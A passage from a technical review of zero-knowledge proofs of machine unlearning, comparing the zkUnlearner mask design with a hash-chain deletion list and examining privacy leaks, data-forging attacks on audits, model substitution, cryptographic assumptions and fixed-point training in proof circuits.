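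*zkUnlearner* criticizes the design for exposing the hashes on the deletion list to all parties. In fact the lender keeps the list to itself and publishes only the hash of the whole chain after each iteration. This helps less than one might expect. If the lender deletes a single record $b$ in iteration $i$, the published values satisfy

$$h_{U,i} = \mathrm{Hash}(h_{U,i-1},\, h_b).$$

The neighbour can read both chain hashes in the commitments, so he can combine each of his 64,000 candidates with the old hash and see which gives the new one. If the lender deletes ten records together, the neighbour has to guess all ten at once, and there are about $10^{48}$ combinations even if he knows all ten account numbers.

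Customers who have had records deleted can learn more than he can, because a proof of non-membership contains the hash of every later entry in the chain. If ten customers leave in one batch, the one whose record comes first receives the other nine hashes and can test guesses against each one separately.

| Secret | What a public deletion list reveals | What the published chain hashes and proofs reveal |
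|---|---|---|
| Training data still in use | Nothing | Nothing, unless the lender adds a guessable record on its own |
| Weights | Nothing | Nothing, unless the model is small enough to guess |
| Which records the lender deleted | Any record that someone can guess | Any guessable record deleted on its own or in a very small batch; also later entries, to customers who receive a proof of non-membership |
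| How many it deleted | The exact number | The number in each batch, from the size of the public circuit |

The number of deleted records is visible because the circuit has separate constraints for each one. The lender could hide the number by filling every batch up to a fixed size with dummy records. It could also prevent anyone from guessing which records were deleted by giving each customer a long random identifier, or by hashing a random value along with each record. Eisenhofer and colleagues note that their hashes hide the data only if there are enough possible inputs, but their design doesn't require identifiers that are hard to guess. They leave a formal definition of privacy to future work.

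### Masking a record in the gradient

*zkUnlearner*, by Nan Wang and colleagues, keeps the deleted record in the committed dataset and makes the training algorithm ignore it. The lender commits to a list of bits called a mask, with a 1 for each record to keep and a 0 for each record to delete. It then retrains the model from the start, multiplying each record's contribution to the gradient by its bit, and proves that it did so.

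In linear regression, the model predicts $p_i = \sum_k x_{ik} w_k + \delta$ for record $i$, where $x_{ik}$ are the record's features, $w_k$ the weights and $\delta$ a constant called the bias. With $y_i$ for the true label and $b_i$ for the mask bit, the gradient for weight $w_j$ over $N$ records is

$$g_j = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ij}\, b_i\,(p_i - y_i), \qquad \hat N = \sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i.$$

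Take four records with one feature each, a model without a bias, and a starting weight of 1. The lender deletes record $b$.

| Record | $x$ | $y$ | Prediction | Error | $x$ × error | Mask bit | Masked term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| $b$ | 2 | 8 | 2 | −6 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| $c$ | 3 | 5 | 3 | −2 | −6 | 1 | −6 |
| $d$ | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 | −4 | 1 | −4 |

Without the mask, the terms add up to −24 and the gradient is −24/4 = −6. With the mask, they add up to −12 and the gradient is −12/3 = −4, the same as the lender would get from a dataset that had never contained $b$. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to 1.4 instead of 1.6. Dividing by 4 instead of 3 would give a gradient of −3, so the deleted record would still slow down training. The circuit has to compute the divisor $\hat N$ from the secret mask, because a public $\hat N$ would reveal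 the number of deletions.

The circuit must also enforce that every entry in the mask is 0 or 1, for example with the constraint $b_i(1-b_i)=0$. Otherwise the lender could enter 0.5 for a record and keep half of its influence. When the lender trains on small batches, the circuit needs a rule for batches in which every record has a 0, because $\hat N$ is then zero and the formula is undefined. Leaving the weights unchanged for that step would be the natural choice.

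Deleting a record changes a bit in the witness but not the number of inputs or multiplications, so the lender can keep using the same circuit and the same commitment to the dataset. With Groth16, it can also keep the public parameters from its original trusted setup. However, the computation to be proved never shrinks, so a lender that has deleted 900 of its 1,000 records still has to prove a computation over all 1,000.

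The mask also has to stay secret. Under the protocol, a customer privately tells the lender which of her records to delete. The lender then publishes a commitment to a mask for every customer, using a mask of all ones for those who want nothing deleted, and each customer checks and signs her own. Outsiders see a new commitment for every customer in every round, so they cannot tell who asked for a deletion or how many people did. A lender with a million customers therefore has to collect a million signatures each round.

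A plain hash of the mask would not hide which records were deleted. If a customer has four records and deletes one, there are only four possible masks, and anyone could hash all four and see which one matches. *zkUnlearner* prevents this by defining commitments with a random input, but it also says that a hash function can serve as a commitment. An implementation that used an ordinary hash would lose the privacy the masks are meant to provide.

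The lender could reveal the same information by trying to save work. In SISA training (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the lender would split its customers into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine their predictions, so a deletion requires retraining only one model. *zkUnlearner* suggests proving only the retraining of the affected models. If each group had a thousand customers, everyone would know which thousand included the person who left. Proofs also can't stop someone from inferring information by comparing the model's answers before and after a deletion. Eisenhofer and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, for which other researchers have proposed definitions.

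### Deleting a feature or changing a label

A customer might be happy for the lender to use her income but not her age. The deletion list tracks whole records, whereas a mask can have a separate bit $b_{ij}$ for every feature of every record. The gradient is then

$$g_j = \frac{1}{\hat N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{ij}x_{ij}\Big(\sum_k b_{ik}x_{ik}w_k + \delta - y_i\Big),$$

where $\hat N$ counts the records that have at least one feature left. The masked feature no longer contributes to the prediction or to the update of its own weight. The same replacement of $x_{ij}$ by $b_{ij}x_{ij}$ works in any model trained by gradient descent, including a neural network. For images, *zkUnlearner* gives the example of someone who wants the pixels showing a face removed and the rest of the picture kept.

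However, the model still treats a masked feature as zero. It will learn from this customer's income and repayments as if she were a newborn if ages are in years, or as if she were of average age if the lender has rescaled ages so that the average is 0. *zkUnlearner* argues that the hash-list design would need placeholder values such as zeros, which count as unauthorized data, but the mask puts the same zeros into the formula. The mask's advantage is that the proof ties each zero to a committed deletion, so the lender can't substitute another value.

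Masking all the features of a record does not fully delete it. The record drops out of the weight updates, but the bias update uses the average error, which still includes $\delta - y_i$ and hence the customer's label. To delete the whole record, the circuit has to mask the error, as in the first formula. This also takes fewer bits, one per record instead of one per feature.

The third kind of mask changes labels, to correct a model that learned from mislabelled or outdated classes. Suppose a lender sorts loans into repaid, late and defaulted, encoded as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and has wrongly recorded a repaid loan as defaulted. Multiplying by a mask can turn 1 into 0 but not 0 into 1, so the lender uses exclusive or (XOR), which flips a bit wherever the mask has a 1. The mask (1, 0, 1) turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0). In a circuit, the XOR of a label bit $y$ and a mask bit $b$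 is $y + b - 2yb$. *zkUnlearner* calls this class-level unlearning, although the record stays in the training data with a different label.

### Keeping deletions permanent

A mask for a single round would not stop the lender from changing a 0 back to a 1 the next time it retrains. *zkUnlearner* therefore has the circuit combine each new mask with the previous one, bit by bit, using the logical operation AND:

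$$b_t^{\text{new}} = b_{t-1} \wedge b_t.$$

For bits, AND is the same as multiplication, so a 0 in the mask stays 0 in every later round. In the example with four records, the mask after the first deletion is (1, 0, 1, 1). Suppose the customer behind $d$ then asks for deletion, and the lender tries to bring $b$ back by submitting (1, 1, 1, 0). The circuit computes (1, 0, 1, 0), so $d$ is deleted and $b$ stays deleted. The previous mask in this formula must be the accumulated one, not just the last set of requests, or a record deleted two rounds ago could return.

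This guarantee applies to positions in a fixed dataset. A lender that gains customers has to commit to more data, and the masks do not stop the new data from including a copy of $b$. The deletion list of Eisenhofer and colleagues would catch an exact copy with the same identifier, but neither design would catch one under a new identifier. Eisenhofer and colleagues considered detecting such copies with a public log of all added data, but pointed out that two honest customers may well have the same data.

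Label changes are not permanent in this sense, because each round's label mask applies to the original labels regardless of earlier corrections. If the lender used a mask of (0, 0, 0) in the next round, the customer's label would return to (0, 0, 1). The lender would then train on the false default again and could produce a valid proof. The customer would notice only when she was asked to sign the new mask. The circuit could require every flipped bit to stay flipped, but then the lender couldn't reverse a correction that turned out to be wrong.

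### The benchmark

Wang and colleagues measured a single training step on a desktop-class computer with an Intel Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. They used Groth16 and batches of 20, 30, 40 and 50 records. The models were a linear regression with four features and a neural network of about 40 weights and biases, with four inputs, four hidden neurons and four outputs.

| | Linear regression | Neural network |
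|---|---|---|
| Masks | Features | Features and labels |
| Extra constraints due to masks | About 1.6% | 0.17% |
| Proving, batch of 50 | 0.37 s | 0.94 s |
| Verification | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| Proof size | 192 bytes | 192 bytes |

Generating the parameters in the trusted setup took 8.9 seconds. The masks add so little to the circuit because they need only one multiplication per feature, while most of the circuit computes commitments. The percentages would be higher with a commitment method that needed less computation.

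*zkUnlearner* presents a single step as more representative than full training because the length of full training varies with the size of the dataset. But the customer needs a proof of the whole retraining run. With 100,000 records in batches of 50, three passes take 6,000 steps. Groth16 proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, so proving the run would probably take about 37 minutes for the linear model and an hour and a half for the network. If setup time grew at the same rate, setup would take about 15 hours. A single circuit for all 6,000 steps would probably need far more than 16 GB of memory.

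The lender could prove each step separately and link the proofs through commitments to the weights in between. The customer would then have to check 6,000 proofs instead of one. Together they would take up a little over a megabyte and take about 20 minutes to verify, at 0.2 seconds each. Groth16 does provide the small proof and short verification time seen in the benchmark, but a full run would keep them only if it fit into one circuit or if the separate proofs could be combined.

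A single step also can't show how accurate the retrained model is, or whether rounding errors from whole-number arithmetic build up over thousands of updates. Since the network has only about 40 parameters, the results are of little use for estimating proving times for the models most companies use.

### Comparison with the hash-list design

*zkUnlearner* states that the hash-list design requires a time-consuming trusted setup for every unlearning request. This fairly describes the first version, from October 2022, which used Groth16, but not the later version, which used Spartan and is the one with the hash chains that *zkUnlearner* describes. In the first version, for a linear model with 1,000 records of one feature each, Eisenhofer and colleagues needed 1 hour 38 minutes to build the circuit for the model update and run its setup, and 34 minutes to produce the proof. They described the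 setup as a one-time effort, but removing a record from the training data normally changes the circuit, which then needs a new setup.

Switching to Spartan only partly answers the objection. The lender still has to compile a new circuit when the number of records changes, and in the fully succinct variant the verifier has to preprocess that circuit. Masks avoid both steps, but the prototype in *zkUnlearner* relies on Groth16, which brings back the trusted setup that the earlier researchers had removed.

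Both versions of the older design trained on one record at a time, so the criticism that it works only with full-batch gradient descent is mistaken. *zkUnlearner* repeats the mistake when it declines to compare running times because the earlier measurements used full batches under completely different settings. The proof system, hardware and number of steps did differ, so a direct comparison would mean little.

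The sounder worry behind this criticism is who chooses the random order of the records. In the first version, Eisenhofer and colleagues wrote all the random values into the circuit. The lender can't change them once the circuit is fixed, but it may be able to pick convenient values when it writes a new circuit after a deletion. *zkUnlearner* adds publicly verifiable sampling to prevent this.

The older design can delete only whole records, as the objection says, but the customer could have her record deleted and submit a new one with the age set to zero. The new record would have a different hash, so the deletion list would not block it. This takes an unlearning step and a training step, and no proof would show that the rest of the record was unchanged.

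*zkUnlearner* also criticizes the length of the non-membership proofs. After a million later deletions, such a proof would contain about 32 megabytes of hashes at 32 bytes each. But the customer can check her record against the commitment from the iteration in which the lender deleted it, so she needs only the later entries from the same batch. The long list is more of a burden for the lender, because the circuit has to process all of it again whenever the lender trains on new records. Each deletion therefore slightly increases the computation needed for every later proof of training.

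## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Suppose that every proof in the lender's history verifies and that the former customer has found her record on the deletion list. She would like to conclude that the record no longer influences the model the lender uses. For that she needs seven further premises:

1. The records in the committed dataset are all that shaped the new weights.
2. Her data is not in that dataset under another identifier.
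3. The lender scores applicants with the committed model.
4. Nobody uses old copies of the model or of her record.
5. The lender made its commitments before it first trained on her record.
6. The agreed algorithm removes a record's influence.
7. The cryptographic assumptions behind the proofs hold.

The security game of Eisenhofer and colleagues rules out a lender putting the identical record back. It relies on the cryptographic assumptions without proving them, and it doesn't establish any of the other six.

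### Different data, same weights

The toy model again starts with a weight of 0 and a learning rate of 0.5, but the lender now trains on batches of two. A batch of 8 and 2 averages 5 and moves the weight to 2.5, and so does a batch of 4 and 6. Someone who sees only the weights before and after can't tell whether the 8 was in the batch.

Forging means accounting for a model update with records other than those that produced it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses this possibility to criticize a common definition of unlearning, which says a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced the same weights. If other records can account for the weights, the model's owner meets this definition without changing the model.

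A log of the training run also doesn't prove that the model was trained without the deleted record. The log contains the intermediate weights, batches and settings, so an auditor can recompute individual steps and compare the results. Such logs were designed to expose thieves, who have a finished model but not its training history. The lender has the full history, and to make the log look as if the deleted record had never been there, it only has to replace the steps that used the record. In a run with three passes through the data, that is three steps.

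The auditor also has to tolerate small discrepancies, because computers do not reproduce a training step exactly. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, explain that the software tries several routines just before a run and picks the fastest for the hardware. The routines add numbers in different orders, and floating-point sums depend slightly on the order.

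Thudi and colleagues proved that any such tolerance is enough for forging if the batches are large. The update from a batch is an average over its $b$ records. If the updates from single records have the mean $\mu$ and total variance $\sigma^2$, the batch average $g$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big[\,\lVert g - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\,\big] \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 records and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches from the same population therefore usually give nearly the same update, regardless of whose records they contain. As the batches grow, the probability that one dataset can account for an entire training run on another approaches 1.

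The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for ordinary batch sizes, because the probabilities for each step multiply. With a 1% chance of failure at each step, the guaranteed probability of success over a run of 6,000 steps is below $10^{-26}$. But a lender that wants to hide one record has to account for only a few steps. In experiments with a small image classifier, Thudi and colleagues matched single updates to within $10^{-4}$, or about $10^{-6}$ with suitably large batches.

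In "On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning", Thudi and colleagues concluded that unlearning can be defined only by the algorithm, not by the model's weights or the sequence of weights during training. A model owner can therefore show an auditor only that it ran a particular procedure. They proposed verifiable computation as a way to show this, and Eisenhofer and colleagues cite their result as the reason for proving the execution of an algorithm.

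### How close a match has to be

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, reaches nearly the opposite result by allowing no discrepancy. It gives conditions under which no other set of records could have produced exactly the same update, and these can be checked quickly on the weights saved during a run. The conditions held at every checkpoint in the experiments, including those classed as forgeable under the earlier method. Baluta and colleagues attribute the contradiction to unstated details in the definitions, and say these details matter because small errors grow during training until the final models differ visibly. In a talk on the work, Baluta suggested that courts could use the test in lawsuits over copyrighted training data.

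Suliman and colleagues consider a tolerance of zero realistic only if the auditor has the original hardware and software. They measured how much honest recomputations differ for fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and found that the errors in known forgeries are larger, often by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who sets the tolerance no higher than the variation between honest recomputations would therefore detect these forgeries.

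Suliman and colleagues also thought that Baluta and colleagues had ruled out exact forging only for the existing methods, so they examined the general case for fully connected networks, where exact forging amounts to solving a system of linear equations. The system may have infinitely many solutions, but most are useless because a forged image must have pixel values between 0 and 255 and a proper label. They conjecture that finding a valid solution may be computationally infeasible even for logistic regression.

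This dispute is about logs, and only part of it applies to SNARKs. A proof system works with whole numbers, and a constraint either holds or fails, so there is no tolerance to exploit. To keep its old weights and prove that they came from other records, the lender would need an exact forgery.

A dishonest lender could also exploit a gap that *zkUnlearner* describes in earlier verifiable designs. It could actually retrain, using only records it is allowed to use, but choose the batches so that the updates resemble those from the original run. The committed weights would follow correctly from the chosen batches, so the proof would verify and an auditor would find no discrepancy. The customer's record would still have influenced the weights through the lender's choice of batches, even though it appears nowhere in the computation. *zkUnlearner* does not measure how much influence could survive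 a full run this way. Baluta and colleagues observed small errors growing, which suggests that a close imitation would be hard to sustain.

The lender's other choices can have the same effect. If it retrains from starting weights that already reflect the record, the new model will reflect it too, even if every later step is correct. The starting weights therefore need to come from a public seed so that others can recompute them.

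### Taking the choice of batches away from the lender

The remedy in *zkUnlearner* is to have a verifiable random function (VRF) choose the batches. The lender generates a secret key and registers the matching public key. From the secret key and an input, the function computes a value that looks random, plus a proof that anyone can check with the public key. Each input has only one valid value, so the lender can't draw again if it dislikes the result. It divides the value by the number of records and uses the remainder as the position of the next record in the batch. (The formula in *zkUnlearner* divides by one less than the number of records, which would exclude at least one record from every batch.)

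A lender that has deleted one of 1,024 records and can choose freely has about $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ possible batches of ten. The VRF prescribes 103 batches for each pass, and the lender has to use them. Suppose one random batch in a million imitated a batch that contained the deleted record. A lender choosing freely would almost certainly have such a batch available, whereas the 103 prescribed batches would include one with a probability of about 0.01%. The true frequency depends on the model, the data and how close a match the lender needs, and *zkUnlearner* leaves it to future research.

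*The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives bounds on forging that hold for any given batch, whatever distribution it came from, so a fair random draw does not stop anyone from looking for substitute data afterwards. The statement being proved has to include the VRF's selection, to tie the lender to the selected batch.

The lender must also fix the key and the inputs beforehand. Otherwise, it could try many keys or inputs, compute the batches each would produce, and keep the most convenient. *zkUnlearner* has the lender register its key but does not specify the inputs. Using the training step's number as the input would remove that choice, but the lender could still compute all the draws in advance and arrange its records to suit them before committing to the dataset. A safer rule would add to every input a public random number that appears only after the lender has committed to its key and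 data.

### Records with nearly the same gradient

Even a fair draw can select a record that contributes the same gradient as the deleted one. In the linear example from *zkUnlearner*'s masking method, with a weight of 1, the deleted record $b$ (feature 2, label 8) contributes −12 to the gradient. A record with feature 3 and label 7 looks different, but its error is −4, so it also contributes −12. At a weight of 1.4, the contributions are −10.4 and −8.4, so the match depends on the current weights.

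*zkUnlearner* therefore adds a check before each update. For every record $m$ in the batch, the lender proves whether

$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_m, y_m) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(x_u, y_u) \rVert \le \xi,$$

where $u$ is the deleted record and $\xi$ a threshold that the parties set in advance. Any record within the threshold counts as a gradient replica. For a batch of 50 and a linear model, the proof takes 0.62 seconds, against 0.37 seconds for the training step. Over a run of 6,000 steps, that would be about an hour for one deleted record, and each further deletion needs its own comparisons. The benchmark does not include the VRF.

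The threshold is hard to choose. Once a model fits its data well, most gradients are close to zero and therefore close to one another, so a threshold that works early in training might flag almost everybody later. Scaling the threshold to the size of the gradients would help, but would enlarge the circuit.

Deciding what to do with the flagged records is even harder. Suppose the check flags a man whose income and repayments happen to match the former customer's. Removing his record too would end the overlap, but the data is his, he has not asked for its deletion, and he may want the lender to consider his good repayment history. If the lender removed every match, a malicious customer could also submit a copy of someone else's record and then request the copy's deletion, which would remove the original from the model as well. Each removal also requires more computation. *zkUnlearner* raises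 these problems of ownership, abuse and resources but leaves open how to deal with the replicas its check can detect.

### The same data under another identifier

Neither design detects a copy of a deleted record under a new identifier. In the example with three records, the lender could have invented a customer with the same repayment history as $b$, and the weight would have risen to 5, just as in the rejected attempt. Eisenhofer and colleagues mention fake users and real ones who collude with the lender, but treat the problem as out of scope.

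Comparing the contents of records without their identifiers would flag exact copies, but it would also flag many real customers. With the 64,000 possible combinations of age, income, late payments, home ownership and outcome from the earlier example, a lender with 100,000 customers has at least 36,000 who exactly match a previous customer. A dishonest lender could also evade the comparison by changing the age in a copied record by a year. The gradient check in *zkUnlearner* would probably flag such a near copy, but it cannot distinguish an invented customer from a real one either.

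A better defence might be to check where the records come from. If each new record needed a signature from a person whose identity a third party had verified, the lender could no longer invent customers and would need accomplices. Eisenhofer and colleagues already assume that users can authenticate themselves, for instance with digital signatures, but they use this to stop people from deleting each other's data.

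If the second customer is real, it is not clear that anything has gone wrong. Thudi and colleagues compare the situation to building a toy castle with bricks borrowed from friends. Two of the borrowed bricks are identical, but only one is in the castle, and the friend who owns that one wants it back. They ask whether the builder may return the other brick instead and leave the castle as it is. A proof of unlearning does not settle this question because it treats each record as separate. It can show that the lender ran the procedure for one customer's record, but not that the model has lost the information in that record.

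### The model in use

After the second iteration in the example, the lender has a committed weight of 2 and a valid proof. But it could still keep the old weight of 3.5 on its server and use it to score applicants without causing any proof of unlearning to fail.

People who can only query a model have little chance of noticing if the provider serves a different version. Balan and colleagues point out that users of an online service cannot tell which version of a model they are using and may get a cheaper one than they paid for, since differences in quality can be hard to detect. Testing the answers for signs of the deleted record does not help much, because a provider can prepare special responses to particular queries without changing the model internally, as *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* observes.

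Eisenhofer and colleagues leave this problem to proofs of inference, which show that a given output came from the committed weights. An applicant checking such a proof has to compare its commitment with the latest one in the lender's history. The commitment from before the deletion is also valid, so a proof that refers to it would pass if the applicant did not know a newer one existed.

The former customer is badly placed to do this checking because she no longer applies for loans and so receives no scores or proofs. She must rely on current applicants, who have little reason to care about her record, or on an auditor who samples the lender's decisions. Sampling only works if the lender cannot predict which decisions the auditor will pick. Otherwise, the lender could use the new model for those and the old one for the rest. Requiring a proof with every score would prevent this but take more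 computation.

A mismatch can also have an honest cause. A company may compress a model before deploying it, which changes the weights and therefore their hash. It would then have to prove the compression as a separate step, or commit to the compressed model and prove that it came from the updated one. Balan and colleagues knew of no complete pipeline that connects data, training and outputs in this way.

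### Old copies

Copies of the old weights and the deleted record can survive in backups, on a developer's laptop or at a company the lender shared them with. A proof shows that someone carried out a computation, but a computation on one copy of a file can't show that no other copies exist. If the lender has published its weights, it can't recall them.

An old model can influence a new one even after the lender stops using it to score applicants. Suppose the lender uses the old model's scores as labels for new records, then trains the new model on those records. The records are in the committed dataset and every training step is correct, but the labels may carry some of what the old model learned from the deleted record into the new model. Neither design checks where labels come from.

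The designs differ in what the lender must keep. In the hash-list design, the lender can erase the record after the unlearning step and keep only its hash, provided that $f_U$ also drops any stored updates that came from the record. With the masks in *zkUnlearner*, every later proof still covers the whole dataset, so the lender needs the deleted record as part of the witness. The gradient check also requires the record, because the lender has to compute its gradient at every step. A lender that uses masks therefore has to store the data that the customer asked it to erase. It might remove her influence from the model but would have trouble meeting a legal duty to erase her data.

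A proof of secure erasure would require a limit on the lender's storage, which is hard to establish for a company with access to cloud storage. The customer would probably have to rely on inspections, contracts and penalties for assurance that the limit holds.

### Models trained without commitments

The example so far assumes that the lender committed to its data and weights from the beginning, but most companies that receive a deletion request have not done this. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (November 2026) groups cryptographic proofs with other methods that require the provider to prepare for verification in advance, keep to a compatible training algorithm, or retain training records. It argues that such methods suit models whose developers planned for them, rather than models that were already finished when a request arrived. The argument is sound, though it also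 favors the paper's own alternative for finished models, which compares the internal representations of the old and new versions.

Suppose the lender trained its model two years ago with ordinary software and now wants to offer proofs. It could not prove that the old weights came from the old data, even if it had kept every batch and setting. The original run used floating-point arithmetic, and the software chose the order of operations as it ran. Suliman and colleagues found that even repeated runs on such systems give slightly different weights. A circuit uses fixed-precision arithmetic and checks for exact equality. It would produce a somewhat different model, so the check would fail.

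The lender could instead commit to the existing weights now and prove only the unlearning update. The commitment would prevent later substitutions, but the customer would have to trust the lender's account of everything before it. The lender could leave some of its training records out of the committed dataset, or commit to weights it had never used. Participants in a medical study might trust such an account, but a customer who suspects the lender of cheating is unlikely to trust its account of two undocumented years.

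Training a new model under proof would solve the problem, because the new model would not depend on the old weights. The lender would have to replace its current model and prove a full training run before it could answer its first request. For a linear model, proving that run would take minutes or hours. If a company starts from a large pretrained model, its commitments would cover only its own fine-tuning. A proof about the fine-tuning would not cover the customer's data if that data was also used in pretraining.

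### What the algorithm removes

If the agreed algorithm is retraining from an independent starting point, a valid proof means that no step of the new run used the deleted record, and only the other premises remain in doubt. With an approximate algorithm, some of the record's influence can remain even when the proof is valid. Amnesiac unlearning, for example, left the toy model at 0.5, where retraining gave 2. With a certified algorithm, a theorem bounds the remaining influence, but Thudi and colleagues point out that an outsider also needs evidence that the owner ran it. For approximate methods without a bound, the customer needs separate evidence that the method works on models and data like the lender's, which a cryptographic proof can't supply.

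### The cryptographic assumptions

The security theorem of Eisenhofer and colleagues holds for any secure SNARK and any collision-resistant hash function, but an implementation has to use particular ones. Theirs runs Spartan on ristretto255, a group built from the elliptic curve Curve25519. *zkUnlearner* runs Groth16 on BN256, a curve that supports pairings.

Groth16 and Spartan both rely on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms. If $P$ is a point on the elliptic curve and $Q = kP$, it is easy to compute $Q$ from $k$ and $P$ but should be infeasible to find $k$ from $P$ and $Q$. Groth16's public parameters encode the secret numbers from the trusted setup as multiples of this kind. Anyone who could compute discrete logarithms could recover the trapdoor, even after an honest setup, and prove deletions that never happened. Spartan has no trapdoor, but its prover commits to the witness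 by adding up multiples of fixed points. A prover who could compute the discrete logarithms relating those points could open the same commitment to different values, which would also break soundness.

The security arguments also rely on idealized assumptions. Groth proved the soundness of Groth16 in the generic group model, which assumes that an attacker can only combine curve points using the standard operations and cannot exploit how a computer represents them. The non-interactive version of Spartan replaces the verifier's random questions with the outputs of a hash function, and its security argument treats those outputs as truly random. Many deployed cryptographic systems depend on such assumptions.

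The commitments to the data depend on a hash function. Eisenhofer and colleagues used Poseidon, which they implemented for ristretto255. Poseidon is much younger than the SHA family, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses in it. If the lender could find collisions, it could commit to one dataset and later use another with the same hash. A cautious lender could switch to SHA and accept a larger circuit.

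A large quantum computer could break both implementations by computing discrete logarithms. Proof systems that rely only on hash functions, such as STARKs, avoid this problem, though their proofs are usually longer.

The US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography cover encryption and signatures but not proofs of computation, so they offer no ready replacement for proof systems that quantum computers could break. Attacks using ordinary computers may also improve.

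If someone broke discrete logarithms, a proof that the customer had received and dated before anyone had the method would still be good evidence of that deletion, but she could no longer rely on the lender's later proofs, including those meant to show that it had not put her record back. The lender would have to move to another proof system, though it could keep its existing commitments if the hash function was still secure. The old proofs would still not leak her data, at least with Groth16, whose zero-knowledge property holds even against someone with unlimited computing power.

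## How a training step is turned into a proof

Retraining and optimization-based unlearning both consist of training steps, so a lender that wants to prove either needs a way to prove one step and link thousands of them. Eisenhofer and colleagues could write every multiplication as a constraint because their largest model had about 50 weights. A network with millions of weights would need far too many constraints. Peng and colleagues note that many systems for neural networks therefore build on the sumcheck protocol, which suits computations arranged in layers. These systems add lookup arguments for operations other than addition and multiplication, and often use recursion to compress the proofs of many steps into one.

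### Training in whole numbers

A finite field has no fractions, so the lender has to turn every number in the training run into a whole number. It uses fixed-point arithmetic, multiplying each number by a public scale, here 256, and rounding the result. A negative number such as −3 becomes $p - 3$, where $p$ is the prime that defines the field.

For example, a model with the single weight $w = 0.5$ might train on a record with $x = 2$ and $y = 3$, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1.

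| Quantity | Real arithmetic | Scaled by 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 128 |
| Input | 2 | 512 |
| Label | 3 | 768 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 26 (rounded from 25.6) |
| Prediction | 1 | 128 × 512 / 256 = 256 |
| Error | −2 | 256 − 768 = −512 |
| Gradient | −4 | −512 × 512 / 256 = −1,024 |
| Change in weight | +0.4 | 26 × 1,024 / 256 = 104 |
| New weight | 0.9 | 232, which stands for 0.90625 |

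The proof certifies that the weight went from 128 to 232. If the lender trained with ordinary software, got a weight of 0.9 and committed to 230, the nearest whole number after scaling, the check would fail.

The divisions by 256 are necessary because multiplying two scaled numbers squares the scale. Without them, numbers would gain eight bits with each successive multiplication and outgrow a 254-bit field after about 30. But division with rounding is not a field operation. As *Verifiable Computing for Approximate Computation* illustrates, older techniques could verify that 1.11 × 2.22 = 2.4642, but not that the product rounds to 2.46. The lender can prove the rounding by supplying a quotient $q$ and a remainder $r$ and showing that

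$$P = 256\,q + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 256,$$

where $P$ is the number to divide. It must also show that $q$ lies in the expected range. The equation alone would prove nothing. For $P = 65{,}536$ the right quotient is 256, but $q = 300$ and $r = -11{,}264$ satisfy it too. In a matrix product, the lender can add up a whole row of products before it divides, so it needs one such check per entry of the result and not one per multiplication.

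A finer scale brings the two runs closer together. With 16 binary digits after the point instead of eight, the new weight would be about 0.90002. A coarse scale can stop training altogether. At scale 256, a learning rate of 0.0001 rounds to 0, so no weight changes. If the parties agreed on such a circuit for unlearning, the lender could prove that it had run every step even though its weights had not changed.

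The lender can either train in the circuit's arithmetic from the start or show that the proved run stays close to the ordinary one. Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, take the second route for one source of error. Their system proves that a model owner trained with differential privacy, which means limiting the size of each record's gradient and adding random noise. If rounding changes each component of the noise by at most $2^{-f}$, they bound the distance between the ideal and the actual weights after $T$ steps by

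$$\lVert \theta_T - \tilde\theta_T \rVert_2 \;\le\; \eta\, T \sqrt{d}\; 2^{-f},$$

where $d$ is the number of weights and $\eta$ the learning rate. For their largest network, with 11.2 million weights, a learning rate of 0.01 and $f = 24$, the bound after 6,000 steps is about 0.012. However, it assumes that later steps do not magnify earlier errors. This is true of linear regression with a small enough learning rate, but not of neural networks in general, where Baluta and colleagues saw small errors grow. For a neural network it is safer to train in the circuit's arithmetic.

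Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, object that such proofs cover a different computation from the one that graphics processors (GPUs) normally run. They consider this acceptable for a model's outputs but not for training, because they want to prove which operations a developer's hardware performed. The former customer only needs the lender to train the whole-number model without her record and use that model to score applicants. It makes no difference to her that ordinary training would have given slightly different weights.

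### Matrix products by sumcheck

Most of the work in training a neural network is matrix multiplication. Suppose the lender claims that $AB = C$ for

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The multilinear extension of $A$ is the polynomial

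$$\tilde A(i,k) = (1-i)(1-k)\cdot 1 + (1-i)k\cdot 2 + i(1-k)\cdot 3 + ik\cdot 4.$$

It returns the entries of $A$ when $i$ and $k$ are 0 or 1, and it also has a value at every other point in the field. A matrix with $2^\ell$ rows and columns gets a polynomial of the same kind in $2\ell$ variables, one for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. If $C$ is the correct product, then for all $u$ and $v$

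$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}} \tilde A(u,k)\,\tilde B(k,v).$$

The verifier tests this equation at one random point, which it chooses after the lender has committed to the matrices. With the small values $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the exchange goes like this:

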